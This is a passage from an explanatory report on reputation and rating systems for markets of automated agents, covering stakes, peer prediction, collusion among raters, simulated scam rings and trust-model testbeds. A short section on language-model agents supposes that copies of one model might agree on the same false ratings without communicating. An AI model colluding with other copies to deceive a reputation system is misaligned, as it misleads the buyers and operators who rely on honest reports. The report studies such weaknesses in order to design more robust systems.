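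Stakes work less well when locking up money is expensive. If a locked dollar forgoes a 3% return each round, keeping it locked forever costs an honest seller 30 cents in today's money, while a cheat loses the whole dollar. If the forgone return is higher than 1 − β, which is 10% a round here, honesty costs more per staked dollar than cheating does. A larger stake can then make cheating more tempting for sellers with a lot of business. Gatta and colleagues prove that, in the slow-changing case, a larger stake never turns an honest seller into a cheat as long as the forgone return is below the fee rate. They leave open what happens when the stake costs more than the fee brings in.

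Stakes can also lead honest sellers to put in less effort. Effort attracts more business later, but more business requires a larger stake. If the stake is 30% and the seller gives up a 3% return on it, the seller keeps 5.1 cents of each 6-cent fee, so it has less reason to improve its forecasts. For sellers that always stay honest, Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger stake never raises the best level of effort and may lower it. They recommend using the smallest stake that prevents cheating and letting it earn a return while locked.

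Sellers also tend to put in less effort as their score rises, because raising it further attracts less extra business. They tend to put in more as their record grows longer, because buyers respond more to a good score when a long record supports it.

### Paying for reports that match

Both scores and stakes depend on raters telling the truth, and raters may have reasons not to. Jurca and Faltings (2003), in *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism*, point out that an honest report mostly helps the rater's competitors. If the orchard's agent praises a good forecaster, other orchards may compete for the forecaster's services. A false complaint would keep those orchards away.

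Jurca and Faltings propose brokers that buy and sell ratings. Before a deal, an agent buys its partner's recent ratings from a broker. Afterwards it can sell the broker a rating of the partner, good or bad, but the broker pays only if the next rating of the same partner matches. These payments use a separate currency that agents can't exchange for their other earnings. An agent whose ratings rarely match runs out of this currency and can no longer buy ratings.

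The scheme works if behaviour comes in streaks, with good deals likely to follow good ones and bad deals likely to follow bad ones. In Jurca and Faltings' simulation, agents cooperated again 88% of the time after cooperating and cheated again 60% of the time after cheating. At these rates, an honest rater matches the next honest rating about 82% of the time, compared with 77% for a rater that always reports "good".

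Paying raters for matching the next rating can reward lying when a forecaster's past results don't affect its next one. Suppose such a forecaster is right 90% of the time. An honest rater matches the next honest rating 82% of the time, but a rater that always reports "good" matches it 90% of the time. Jurca and Faltings prove that no payment based on later ratings can fix this if the forecaster's results are independent and raters know its success rate.

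Jurca and Faltings simulated 5,000 agents and ten brokers. A tenth of the agents always lied about their partners, and another tenth lied half the time. Both groups eventually ran out of the brokers' currency. The service prevented about 40% of the deals in which one side would have cheated. Jurca and Faltings calculated that honest reports earn more than reversed ones as long as fewer than half of all reports are false. But the liars in the simulation acted independently, and they acknowledge that two colluding agents can defeat the scheme, because one can file false praise for the other.

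### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes a method that doesn't need streaks. It assumes that a product's quality is fixed and that each rater gets a noisy impression of it. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product gives a good experience 85% of the time, and a bad one 45%. After a bad experience, a rater should still expect a 54% chance that the next rater will have a good one, so paying it simply for agreeing with the next rater would encourage it to hide the bad experience.

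Peer prediction instead treats each report as a forecast of another rater's report. The operator uses Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that the other rater will report "good", which is 71% if the first rater reports "good" and 54% if the first rater reports "bad". The operator then scores this forecast against the other rater's actual report using a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives forecasters their highest expected score when they report their true beliefs.

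One such rule sets the payment to the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, the rater with the bad experience expects a payment of −0.69 if it reports honestly and −0.75 if it lies. The operator can add a constant to make all payments positive, and scale them up to cover the effort of rating or outweigh a bribe. The operator does the calculation, so the rater only has to report its experience.

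Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, give a simpler set of payments for people rating a plumber. The same numbers can describe a forecaster. Buyers believe that it is good with probability 0.8, and that a good forecaster satisfies 90% of buyers and a bad one 15%. After a good forecast, a buyer expects another buyer to be satisfied with probability 0.87. After a bad forecast, that falls to 0.39. The operator pays only for matching reports:

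| Buyer's report | Payment if the other report is "good" | Payment if the other report is "bad" | Expected payment after a good forecast | Expected payment after a bad forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | $1.54 | $0 | $1.34 | $0.60 |
| "Bad" | $0 | $2.62 | $0.34 | $1.60 |

An honest report earns the buyer $1 more than a lie, whichever forecast the buyer received. Matching "bad" reports earn more than matching "good" ones because bad forecasts are less common.

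### When raters agree on a lie

These payments reward honesty only if the other buyer is honest too. Honest buyers earn about $1.40 per report on average. If they all agree to report "good", they earn $1.54 each, and if they all agree to report "bad", they earn $2.62, so the operator would be paying for bad-mouthing. Jurca and Faltings show that in every truthful payment scheme that compares a good-or-bad rating with only one other rating, buyers can earn more by agreeing on a lie than by being honest.

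Miller and colleagues suggest several ways to counter collusion among raters. The operator can fund each rater's payment from the other raters, so that they can't all gain by colluding, although some might still gain at the expense of others. It can also collect all the reports before randomly choosing which ones to compare, which makes collusion harder to coordinate. It can also look for suspicious patterns and pay an outside expert to check them.

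Jurca and Faltings instead change what the operator rewards. Even a good forecaster sometimes fails, so honest reports shouldn't always agree. With four buyers, the operator can pay for a report only when exactly two of the other three match it. In the forecaster example, their formula gives about $6.29 for a "good" report and $12.36 for a "bad" one. Honest buyers then earn about $1.82 on average, while buyers who all report the same thing earn nothing. A small extra payment for contradicting a unanimous group gives each of them a reason to break the agreement. Four is the smallest number of reports for which this works.

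The guarantee is weaker against better-organised colluders. If buyers can agree in advance on different roles, with some always reporting "good" and others always "bad", no payment scheme can eliminate every stable pattern of lying, but a scheme can still make lying less profitable than honesty. If buyers learn one another's experiences before they report, no scheme can make honesty strictly better for everyone.

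Collusion among buyers is easier to resist when other buyers are honest. Jurca and Faltings calculated payments for 5,000 randomly generated markets in which colluders couldn't share their earnings. Making the payments resist collusion added little to their cost when fewer than a third of the buyers colluded, but the cost rose exponentially beyond that. Once more than half collude, no payments can make honesty a colluder's best choice regardless of what the other colluders do.

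Sybil identities are harder to handle because one owner collects all their payments. Jurca and Faltings prove that payments can be designed to make the owner report honestly if at least one other report is honest, but these payments can be too expensive to use. If the owner controls every report, no payment scheme works.

The payments also have to outweigh whatever a rater could gain outside the scheme by lying. In the table, honesty has an advantage of $1. For forecasts that cost a cent, an operator might cut all the payments a thousandfold, which would reduce that advantage to a tenth of a cent. That may cover the effort of filing a report, but it won't stop a rival that expects a false complaint to bring it $5 in extra sales.

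To set these payments, an operator must know what buyers believe about the forecaster before they buy. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) considers operators that don't know this. It proves that, in a large class of schemes, raters can't earn strictly more by being honest than by all agreeing to swap the labels, reporting "good" for bad forecasts and "bad" for good ones. It also gives a scheme in which raters earn at least as much by being honest as by swapping, and strictly more than by all telling any other lie in the same way. An operator could probably detect a complete swap by buying a few forecasts itself.

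People don't always respond to such payments as the theory predicts. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) cites laboratory experiments in which participants sometimes lied. The experimenters told them only the payoffs, but a real operator could also explain why honesty is a good strategy if others are honest.

### Uncertain assumptions for language-model agents

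Jurca and Faltings expected automated agents to follow incentives more reliably than people, because programmers would design them to maximize their earnings. That describes many scripted agents but perhaps not language-model agents, whose choices depend on their training and instructions.

One doubtful assumption is that a seller's discount factor is stable. In the slow-changing version of Gatta and colleagues' model, raising it from 0.9 to 0.925 removed every seller's reason to cheat. In the example at the start of this section, a seller with a factor below 0.75 would cheat even if the market then banned it forever, because its honest income would be worth less than 40. An owner who plans to shut an agent down after the frost season may care much less about its future income than one who plans to run it for years. The agent's own choices might also change with a new prompt or an updated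 model. It is an open question whether language-model agents behave as if they had a stable discount factor.

Peer prediction requires raters to start with the same beliefs and receive noisy signals with a common cause, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024). Copies of one language model might meet the first condition better than people do. But Miller and colleagues also assume that, for a product of given quality, raters' errors are independent. If ten copies misread a forecast in the same way, their reports will agree and the operator will reward the shared mistake. Copies that reason alike might even settle on the same lie without communicating.

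The models of sellers and raters are also hard to combine. Gatta and colleagues study sellers that choose when to cheat, but they assume accurate feedback. Peer prediction encourages accurate feedback, but it assumes that sellers don't change their quality strategically. When a seller cheats only some buyers, one buyer's experience no longer predicts another's, so an honest victim's complaint may not match the other reports. The operator can avoid this problem if it has independent evidence. For example, if a public weather station records the valley's temperature each morning, the operator can check each buyer's rating against that record instead of against another buyer's rating.

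## Simulated markets with scripted traders

Models of a single seller or rating leave out most of a market, including buyers who learn from experience and sellers who compete for them. A simulation can include these by running every purchase between scripted agents, which follow fixed rules written by the researcher. In 2019 Kolonin and colleagues, the SingularityNET team behind the payment-weighted score, simulated six months of trading among 1,000 agents to test how well that score protected honest buyers and ranked honest sellers.

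### How the simulated market runs

The market has 900 buyers and 100 sellers, a ratio of nine to one. The ratio comes from an earlier study of the same formula, *A Reputation System for Marketplaces* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2019), which based it on figures from 16 real marketplaces, from Amazon to niche sites. A fifth of the agents are bad. If that share holds for both buyers and sellers, there are 20 scam sellers, 180 accomplice buyers, 80 honest sellers and 720 honest buyers.

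Honest buyers purchase what they need, rate the seller and stop buying from sellers that disappoint them. The accomplices work as a ring to stuff the ballot, buying from the scam sellers and rating them highly. After each period, the system turns the new ratings and payments into scores. In the baseline, honest buyers ignore the scores and try unfamiliar sellers at random. In the other versions, they pick the highest-scoring seller, choose with probability proportional to score, or choose at random among sellers above a threshold.

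The researchers also vary how much honest buyers pay per purchase compared with the ring. They call the market unhealthy if honest purchases are 10 times as large as the ring's, semi-healthy at 20 times and healthy at 100 times. Payment weighting should work best in the healthy market, where fake purchases are cheapest relative to real ones.

### Small savings and a large loss

In the healthy market, with the settings Kolonin and colleagues chose, every agent classified as honest was honest (precision 1.00), and 97% of honest agents were classified as honest (recall 0.97). Losses to scams fell by a third, from 0.06% of honest buyers' spending to 0.04%, but this saved only two cents per $100 spent.

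In the unhealthy market, with the default score and conservatism (the share of the old score that carries over) both at 0.1, using the scores raised loss to scam from 0.06% to 1.28%, which cost honest buyers an extra $1.22 per $100. Profit from scam rose from 2.2% to 36.5%. These results come from different markets and settings, so they don't give the system's average effect, but they show that bad settings can cost buyers far more than good settings save them.

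There was little to save because the baseline buyers already protected themselves well. If they had picked a seller at random every time, they would have lost about 20% of their spending. Remembering who had cheated them cut the loss to 0.06%. Memory works well here because the scam sellers keep the same names for six months and each buyer makes many purchases. An agent that buys one frost forecast a year would get much less help from its own memory.

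The baseline loss is also the same in the healthy and unhealthy markets. Without scores, the size of the ring's fake purchases has no effect on honest buyers.

### How a score can increase fraud

Suppose a buyer tries sellers until one satisfies it, then stays with that seller. In a category with eight honest sellers and two scammers, a buyer that searches at random meets an average of 2/9 of a scammer before it finds an honest seller. If the ring has pushed both scammers to the top of the list, a buyer that follows the list meets both. The score increases the buyer's losses ninefold, even though the buyer never returns to a scammer.

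Whether the ring reaches the top depends on how its total of weighted ratings compares with an honest seller's. The earlier study shows this clearly, because its script is simple enough to work out by hand. Bad agents trade ten times as often as honest ones. Honest buyers give honest sellers ratings between 0.25 and 1, which average about 0.625, and the ring always gives its own sellers 1. If honest purchases are r times as large as fake ones, then:

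honest seller's total / scam seller's total = 0.625 × r / 10

At r = 10 the ratio is 0.625, so the scammers lead. At r = 20 it is 1.25, and the honest sellers lead. The order changes at r = 16. Kolonin and colleagues also calculated scores without showing them to buyers. Their average correlation with true honesty rose from −1.00 at r = 10 to 0.99 at r = 20. With the payments alone as ratings, the two totals should tie at r = 10, and the final correlation there was −0.04.

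The same arithmetic explains why ratings that weren't weighted by payment gave no protection in any of the three markets. Each scam seller's total is 16 times an honest seller's. Scammers' scores averaged 1.00 and honest sellers' averaged 0.09. Buyers who required a score of at least 0.4 still lost 1.1% of their spending, the same as without scores.

Taking the logarithm of payments was harmful because it limits the influence of big spenders, who here were the honest buyers. If honest buyers pay 100 and the ring pays 1, the logarithm reduces the difference in weight from a hundredfold to less than sevenfold, which isn't enough to offset ten times as many fake purchases as real ones. With logarithms, the correlation was −1.00 even in the study's healthiest market.

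Weighting by the full payment worked better, reducing the loss from 1.1% to 0.8% at r = 10, 0.7% at r = 20 and 0.1% at r = 100. Kolonin and colleagues concluded that it may be safer to have no reputation system when scam trade is comparable in volume to honest trade.

Low conservatism probably contributed to the large loss in the later study. With conservatism at 0.1, an honest seller that sells nothing in one period can lose 90% of its score. It then attracts fewer buyers, which makes another period without sales more likely. The ring's accomplices can make sure that the ring's sellers never have a period without sales.

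### Good rankings with poor protection

The earlier study also varied conservatism while keeping everything else the same. The table shows the results with payment weighting, r = 20 and a default score of 0.9. Buyers chose at random among sellers with scores of at least 0.4.

| Conservatism | Loss to scam | Average correlation with true honesty | Honest agents' average score | Scammers' average score |
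|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.39 |

A conservatism of 0.9 ranked agents best, separating honest agents from scammers almost perfectly, but it gave buyers no protection. The scammers' average score was just below the threshold, so their scores must often have been above it. Their scores also started at 0.9, and a score that keeps 90% of its value each period takes eight periods to fall below 0.4, even if the seller earns nothing new. By then, many buyers would already have met the scammers and learned to avoid them on their own.

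At a conservatism of 0.1, buyers lost much less, but honest sellers did worse. Their average score was 0.65, with a typical error of 0.57, about what would result if a third of them scored 0 and the rest scored 1. A seller that falls below the threshold gets no new buyers, and without sales its score can't recover. Buyers in this simulation are safer partly because they have fewer honest sellers to choose from.

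Counting bad ratings as negative numbers ("downrating") made the two goals diverge even further. At r = 20 it cut the loss to 0.1%, yet at a default and conservatism of 0.5 the scammers' average score was 0.71. Kolonin and colleagues suggest that buyers dropped the scammers so quickly that the scammers received few further bad ratings, and the ring's good ratings then lifted them back above the threshold. Each time they returned, only buyers who hadn't dealt with them before were at risk.

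The study is inconsistent about which combination is best. Its text recommends a default of 0.9 with a conservatism of 0.1, while the caption of its results table labels a default of 0.1 with a conservatism of 0.5 as the "winning" row. Both had a loss of 0.4%. But in the later study's unhealthy market, the large increase in fraud occurred with a conservatism of 0.1, so an operator can't safely reuse one market's setting in another.

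### Why the way of choosing matters

The three ways of using scores give different results as a ring raises its sellers' scores. Suppose eight honest sellers all score 0.5 and two scammers both have the score in the first column. The other columns give the chance that a new buyer's first purchase goes to a scammer. A buyer choosing at random would have a 20% chance of buying from a scammer.

| Scammers' score | Buyer takes highest score | Buyer chooses in proportion to score | Buyer chooses at random above 0.4 |
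|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 18% | 20% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 22% | 20% |

Buyers who choose the seller with the highest score are safe until the scam ring outscores the best honest seller, and then every new buyer gets cheated. With a threshold, losses also jump at 0.4, but they are limited to the scammers' share of the sellers that pass. Buyers who choose in proportion to score always face some risk, but small errors in the scores cause only small changes in their losses.

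How buyers choose sellers also affects later scores. The 2019 formula rewards sales volume, so when every buyer picks the top-scoring seller, that seller's lead over equally good rivals grows. This may help explain why Kolonin and colleagues found that scores matched honest sellers' quality more closely when buyers chose in proportion to score.

### What counts as a healthy market

The later study defines a "healthy" market in two ways. Its text uses the size of each payment, with ratios of 10, 20 and 100. A caption instead uses the ratio of honest to scam trade by total volume, where a market is unhealthy below 75, semi-healthy from 75 to 200, and healthy above 200.

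The reported results make it possible to compare the two definitions. Profit from scam and loss to scam both start from what honest buyers pay scammers, so dividing the first by the second gives honest spending relative to the ring's:

volume ratio = profit from scam / loss to scam

In the unhealthy market's baseline, this ratio is 2.2 / 0.06, or about 37. In the other two markets, it is about 73 and 370. The market at 73 is semi-healthy according to the text but just below the boundary in the caption, though rounding could explain the difference.

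The definitions differ much more between the two studies. In the earlier study, payment ratios of 10, 20 and 100 correspond to volume ratios of only 4, 8 and 40, because the ring trades ten times as often. Its "healthy" market would therefore be unhealthy by the caption in the later study. In that market, at a volume ratio of 40, scores cut losses from 1.1% to 0.1%. In the later study, at a volume ratio of 37, scores raised losses from 0.06% to 1.28% at one pair of settings. An operator therefore can't predict from the volume ratio alone whether scores will help.

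### Scammers who change their names

No agent enters, leaves or changes identity in the 2019 market, so it can't be used to test whitewashing or the cold start, and its tests of the default score are weaker. At a conservatism of 0.1, the results for defaults of 0.1 and 0.9 were identical in the semi-healthy and healthy markets. Only 10% of the default remains after one update and 1% after two, and with no newcomers, no agent receives the default later. In a real market, the default would affect every new seller.

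*A Liquid Democracy System for Human-Computer Societies* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2022) simulates a market in which scammers change identities. In this market, 5% of sellers and 5% of buyers are dishonest, but they trade as often as honest agents and for the same amounts, so their payments no longer distinguish them. At the end of each campaign, the whole ring abandons its accounts and returns under new names. The table shows loss to scam for 1,000 agents over half a year.

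| Length of campaign | No scores | Plain ratings | Weighted by payment | Also weighted by rater's time on the market | Also weighted by rater's total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 182 days | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 92 days | 3.0% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 30 days | 3.9% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 days | 4.4% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The first column shows that whitewashing makes private memory largely ineffective. With a new name every ten days, buyers lost 4.4% of their spending, close to the 5% they would have lost if they remembered nothing. Plain ratings increased losses at every campaign length. Payment weighting helped little against long campaigns, as expected when the ring pays as much per purchase as everyone else.

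Weighting ratings by how long the rater has been on the market worked best overall. With ten-day campaigns it cut losses by 96%, because the ring's buyers were always new and their praise hardly counted. But the scripted ring has no reason to keep replacing its buyers, since honest buyers learn to avoid scam sellers, not the accounts that praised them. If the ring changed only its sellers' names, its buyers' ratings would gain weight with every campaign. A ring could also open its buyer accounts months in advance. Weighting by total spending would make such accounts more expensive, but only if the money doesn't return to their owner.

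Weighting by account age also reduces the influence of honest new buyers, and the study reports no separate results for them or for new honest sellers. Its evidence therefore supports using the rule against rings that discard all their accounts, but a well-informed ring would keep some.

### When the false information is gossip

The markets described so far all have a shared score. Agents can also ask one another about sellers, and Quattrociocchi and Conte used a simulation to study when it helps to pass on opinions that the speaker doesn't necessarily hold. Their simulated market has 15 buyers and 100 sellers whose goods have a fixed quality between 1 and 100. In each turn, a buyer asks one question, makes one purchase and answers any questions it receives. When a seller runs out of stock, a new seller with similar characteristics replaces it under a new identity, so buyers have to keep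 searching.

In one version of the simulation, buyers share only their own opinions of sellers (image). In the other, they can also pass on hearsay (reputation). When buyers told the truth, they reached the same quality of purchases in both versions, but faster with hearsay. Their "I don't know" answers also became less frequent over time with hearsay, but stayed common with image alone.

The researchers then made a growing share of the informants lie. Hearsay was more sensitive to lying than image alone, but it still led to better purchases until about 60% of informants were liars. Beyond that, it spread false evaluations faster than true ones, and buyers did better with image alone. These liars are buyers who give false information, not sellers who defraud customers, so the figure can't be compared with the 20% of bad agents in the SingularityNET market. The threshold is approximate even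 for this market, because with 15 buyers each additional liar raises the share by almost seven percentage points. It could also depend on the number of buyers or how often sellers change.

Passing on hearsay helps when informants are mostly honest but each has seen few sellers, because it puts more information in circulation. Its value also depends on how it spreads. In the simulations of *Realistic gossip in Trust Game on networks* (2025), cooperative agents suffered when gossip spread mainly through local contacts, because they couldn't tell who the defectors were. Realistic gossip increased total resources but was also more likely to promote defection.

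### Liars who sound right

The gossip simulation varies how many informants lie, but how they lie also matters. In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022), agents talk about how honest they and the others are. Nothing is for sale, and an agent's reputation is the others' estimate of how often it tells the truth. Most agents have a 10% chance of giving themselves away when they lie. Otherwise, listeners judge a statement by the speaker's reputation and by how well it fits their existing beliefs.

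A liar can sound credible by estimating what the listener believes and repeating it with a small change, because most of the statement is then the listener's own opinion. An honest agent reports what it thinks, which may contradict the listener and sound like a lie.

In three-agent games, run 100 times per set-up, a mostly dishonest agent with no special strategy had an average reputation of about 0.2. When it lied in every conversation, and so never made a damaging admission, its reputation rose to about 0.4. It did better still when it also flattered others and sought out less reputable partners. The most honest agent told the truth 97% of the time, but its reputation averaged only about 0.65 even when no agent used a special strategy. Its results clustered near 0.93 and 0.33, so in some runs the other agents took it for a liar.

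Repetition can also make listeners less suspicious. They judge each statement by comparing how surprising it is with the median surprise of the last ten they heard. In one test, an agent kept claiming to be almost perfectly honest. Sceptical listeners trusted it less at first, but after five rounds their standard for surprise had shifted and their trust began to rise. The most sceptical listener was the most affected, because the claims had surprised it most. Any reputation system that learns what is normal from recent reports could have a similar weakness, since an attacker can supply many of those reports.

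The agents are simplified models of people, and the size of these effects depends on how Enßlin and colleagues modeled belief. But the game points to a risk in designs that discount ratings far from the consensus. They can discount the one buyer that has noticed a seller getting worse, while still counting a careful liar whose ratings stay close to the consensus.

Runs with the same rules can end differently because of the random numbers alone. When the dishonest agent sought out reputable listeners and talked mostly about itself, the group's opinion froze and kept the agent's reputation down in about half the runs, but in about a tenth its reputation reached the top. The first 2019 market study gives a single figure for each combination of settings and no measure of how much results vary between runs, so a small difference between two of its settings could be chance. Chance is unlikely to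 explain the change in correlation from −1.00 to 0.99, which is large and also follows from the arithmetic.

### What scripts can and can't test

Scripts are good for finding failures. A scripted ring whose members bought from each other and gave perfect ratings was enough to defeat unweighted scores, and a thinking attacker could always copy that tactic. Scripts also let a researcher change one rule and keep everything else the same, which is how the SingularityNET team separated the effects of conservatism from those of payment weighting. In a live market, both might change at once, and nobody would know for certain which agents were honest.

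Success against a script is much weaker evidence. The scripted ring doesn't respond to falling scores by raising its payments or keeping its oldest accounts. Scripted honest sellers also can't improve their service, complain about a low score or leave, so a simulation may measure the losses from fraud correctly but leave out the harm of driving good sellers away.

The 2019 studies also can't show whether a scam is profitable, because they leave out real transaction costs, which Kolonin and colleagues list as future work. Prost similarly notes that when an attack on a simulated publishing network leads to a rise in rank, this doesn't show that the attack is profitable until its costs are known. Prost adds that a fall in rank rules out a profit for an attacker who cares only about rank.

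Traders that learn can remove some of these limits. In *Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets*, Yamamoto and Hayashi (2025) simulated 2,000 sellers and 2,000 buyers using Q-learning, a method in which an agent tries different actions and gradually favours those that have earned it more. Sellers could choose only among four strategies, which emphasised price, quality, trust or a mixture. None was a coordinated fraud, and learning can't reveal an attack that isn't among the available actions. The researchers used activity on Kaggle, a data-science site, to estimate what buyers value, but they had to treat votes for datasets as purchases, so the buyers' behaviour still rests partly on an assumption.

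*Extending Liquid Rank Toward Multi-Source Reputation Aggregation* (Znidar and Kolonin, 2026) adds scores from outside sources, such as an identity check, to the SingularityNET formula. In its example, raising an outside score with a weight of 20% from 0.5 to 1 immediately lifts an agent's overall score from 0.5 to 0.6, without any sales. This could help honest newcomers through the cold start, but it would help a scammer who passes the check just as much. Znidar and Kolonin illustrate the formula with small synthetic examples and say that its resistance to manipulation still needs to be simulated before anyone deploys it.

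## Shared testbeds and attackers built to beat the score

Researchers who test their own reputation system in their own simulation usually find that it works best. Jelenc, Hermoso and colleagues (2013), in *Decision making matters*, consider this predictable, because designers build such tests around the features of the new system. A complete test would also include markets that break the system's assumptions. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) is a typical case. It compares a trust model called ACT with earlier models on its own testbed, where colluding witnesses always team up with one type of malicious provider. Collusion hurt every model, and ACT limited the damage significantly better than the others. That result may well hold for this form of collusion, but another designer might have tested a different one.

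### Sixteen scores against the same attackers

In 2006 Schlosser and colleagues noted that most papers proposing a new system compared it with one rival or with no system at all. They tested sixteen formulas on the same agents. The agents traded goods worth between 1 and 100, and were more willing to accept a partner if its score was high and the goods were cheap. The researchers raised the share of one type of hostile agent at a time until a formula stopped giving dependable scores. The table shows the share at which some of the formulas failed.

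| Score | Build-up and cheat | Colluders who praise one another | Agents who rate everyone badly | Agents who never rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest rating only | Withstood 80% | Withstood 80% | 50% | Withstood 80% |
| EigenTrust | No protection | Withstood 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Plain average | No protection | 60% | 70% | Withstood 80% |
| Beta score | No protection | 50% | 70% | Withstood 80% |
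| eBay's net score | No protection | 50% | 60% | Withstood 80% |
| Net score with repeat ratings | No protection | 30% | 70% | Withstood 80% |
| Yu and Singh | No protection | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Sporas | No protection | 30% | 70% | 60% |

No formula is best in every column. The two net scores differ only in whether repeated ratings from the same partner count once or each time. Counting them once raised the share of colluders the score could withstand from 30% to 50%, because two colluders could no longer gain by repeatedly praising each other.

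Schlosser and colleagues' own formula, which divides each rating by the square of its age, did best overall, and only the indiscriminate bad raters defeated it. But they designed it after seeing how the other formulas failed, then tested it against the same agents, so it had much the same advantage as a system tested in its designer's simulation.

The researchers also chose, by trial and error, the score at which the agents would treat another agent as fully trustworthy, for example 120 for eBay's net score, 2 for EigenTrust and 0.8 for the beta score. Sporas performed worst, and they suspected this was partly because their acceptance rule suits systems that allow negative scores, which Sporas does not.

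### The ART competitions

In a competition, designers can't choose which opponents their agents face. *A specification of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed* (2005), by Karen Fullam and colleagues, describes the best-known platform for such competitions. In ART, agents appraise paintings for clients. Each painting comes from one of ten eras, and every agent knows some eras better than others, so agents can gain by buying opinions from rivals, who may lie. In the 2006 competition, a client paid $100 for an appraisal, an opinion cost $10, and a report on another agent's reputation cost $1. More accurate appraisers received more clients in the next round, and the agent with the most money at the end won.

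A team from the University of Southampton beat 16 other entries that year with an agent called IAM. *The ART of IAM*, by Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, describes the agent's strategy. In the final, five agents played ten games of 60 rounds each. IAM averaged a profit of about $131,600 per game, 28% more than the runner-up, Neil.

IAM's advantage came largely from careful statistics. An agent could pay the simulator for an appraisal of its own, with a typical error that depended on what it spent:

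typical error, as a share of the painting's value = s + 0.5 / dollars spent

Here s is lower for eras the agent knows well. If s is 0.5, the error is 100% after spending $1, 62.5% after $4, and 55% after $10. IAM always spent $4, because spending more improved accuracy only slightly.

IAM also estimated each rival's typical error from its past opinions, ignored rivals that were probably lying, and gave the rest weights proportional to 1 / error². If IAM's own error was 60% and a rival's was 30%, their weights would be 0.2 and 0.8, and the combined error would fall to about 27%. In the final, IAM received 10,601 opinions from an accurate rival called Sabatini and 888 from the other three finalists combined.

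This is a form of trust based on direct experience, but IAM never bought a reputation report. Only one finalist bought any, and they made up about 1% of its costs. With just five agents in a game, each could judge the others from its own dealings, and the rules didn't define what a reputation value such as 0.7 meant. Agents could also do well with little trust of any kind. Rivals' opinions made up less than 7% of Neil's costs, and another finalist, Joey, bought none.

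The final standings also depended on an unexplained fault. All five finalists sent more opinions than they were paid for. If they had been paid for every opinion, IAM would still have won, but by only 4%. Frost would have dropped from third to last, and Joey would have risen from last to third. Teacy and colleagues don't argue that the official scores were wrong, because some of the extra opinions may have been unsolicited.

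The 2007 competition increased the number of agents per game from about five to between 25 and 50, so agents could no longer deal regularly with everyone. *IAM agent repeats trust success in ART competition* (Lewis, 2007) reports that Southampton won again, this time by 50%. Luke Teacy, a member of the team, suggested that the larger field gave their agent more chances to find reliable peers. A larger field is a better test of trust, but an agent's bank balance still partly reflects its spending and arithmetic.

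Other researchers found ART hard to use for experiments on a single reputation system. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, objected that every agent both buys and sells, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of its buying strategy or its selling strategy. Prices are also fixed, so an agent can't behave well in small sales and then cheat in a large one.

### Separating the estimate from the decision

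Jelenc and colleagues objected more broadly to testbeds that measure earnings, because most trust models estimate how far to trust each agent but give no rule for acting on that estimate. The tester has to add a rule, and that rule can determine the result.

Suppose one forecaster is right 60% of the time and another 90%. The orchard's agent starts both at a beta score of 0.5, and its first purchase from the weaker forecaster goes well. If the agent always buys from the top scorer, it returns to that forecaster, whose score rises to 0.67 and later settles near 0.6. It may never try the better one, whose score stays at 0.5. If the agent instead chooses with probability proportional to score, it will soon try both and learn which is better. The way the agent chooses therefore affects what it learns and how much it earns, even when the scoring formula is the same.

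Jelenc and colleagues built the Alpha testbed, which can test trust models without a rule for choosing partners. In each round, Alpha chooses a partner, gives every model the same purchase result and opinions, and measures how accurate the models' trust values are. If a model has its own rule, it can choose its partners, and Alpha also measures how much the model gains from them. If the model also chooses whom to ask for opinions, Alpha adds up the cost of those opinions.

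Jelenc and colleagues used Alpha to test five well-known trust models with two different decision rules, and found that the choice of rule affected the models' performance. They recommend testing estimates without a decision rule. This is the fairest way to compare formulas, but an operator also needs to test its formula together with the rule its buyers will use. In a live market, a low score drives buyers away, which cuts off the evidence that could correct it, and a test that supplies the same evidence to every model can't show this effect.

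### Sellers who exploit the market's rules

Kerr and Cohen built a simulated market to run attacks that ART couldn't represent. In a second paper (Kerr and Cohen, 2009), they proposed a general testbed based on this market. Their paper *TREET* describes the Trust and Reputation Experimentation and Evaluation Testbed.

The market in which the attacks are tested has 100 buyers, 1,000 products and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers are honest, a third cheat at random half the time, and a third follow the attack under test. Buyers pay in advance and find out after 14 days whether the seller cheated them. A seller can open as many accounts as it likes. The conditions otherwise favour the reputation system. Buyers always report honestly and receive all of each other's reports, and attackers don't collude.

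Kerr and Cohen attacked five systems, each with weaknesses that they had predicted from its design.

| System | How it judges sellers | Predicted weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | Each buyer learns from its own purchases | Buyers new to the market, whitewashing, exit |
| Beta score | Own purchases plus other buyers' reports, with doubtful reports discounted or discarded | Delay, value imbalance, whitewashing, exit |
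| TRAVOS | Own purchases first, then weighted reports | Similar to the beta score |
| Yu and Singh | Own purchases first, then referrals through neighbours | Delay, value imbalance, whitewashing, exit |
| Basic Trunits | Sellers need enough "trust units" to make a sale | Surplus units, whitewashing, exit |

In a *delay* attack, a seller cheats every customer during the 14 days before the first complaint, while its score stays high. In an *exit* attack, a seller cheats every customer just before it leaves the market.

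*Value imbalance* is a form of build-up and cheat that works when large and small sales count equally. A seller that completes ten honest $1 sales has a beta score of 0.92. If it then takes $500 for a product it never ships, its score falls only to 0.85.

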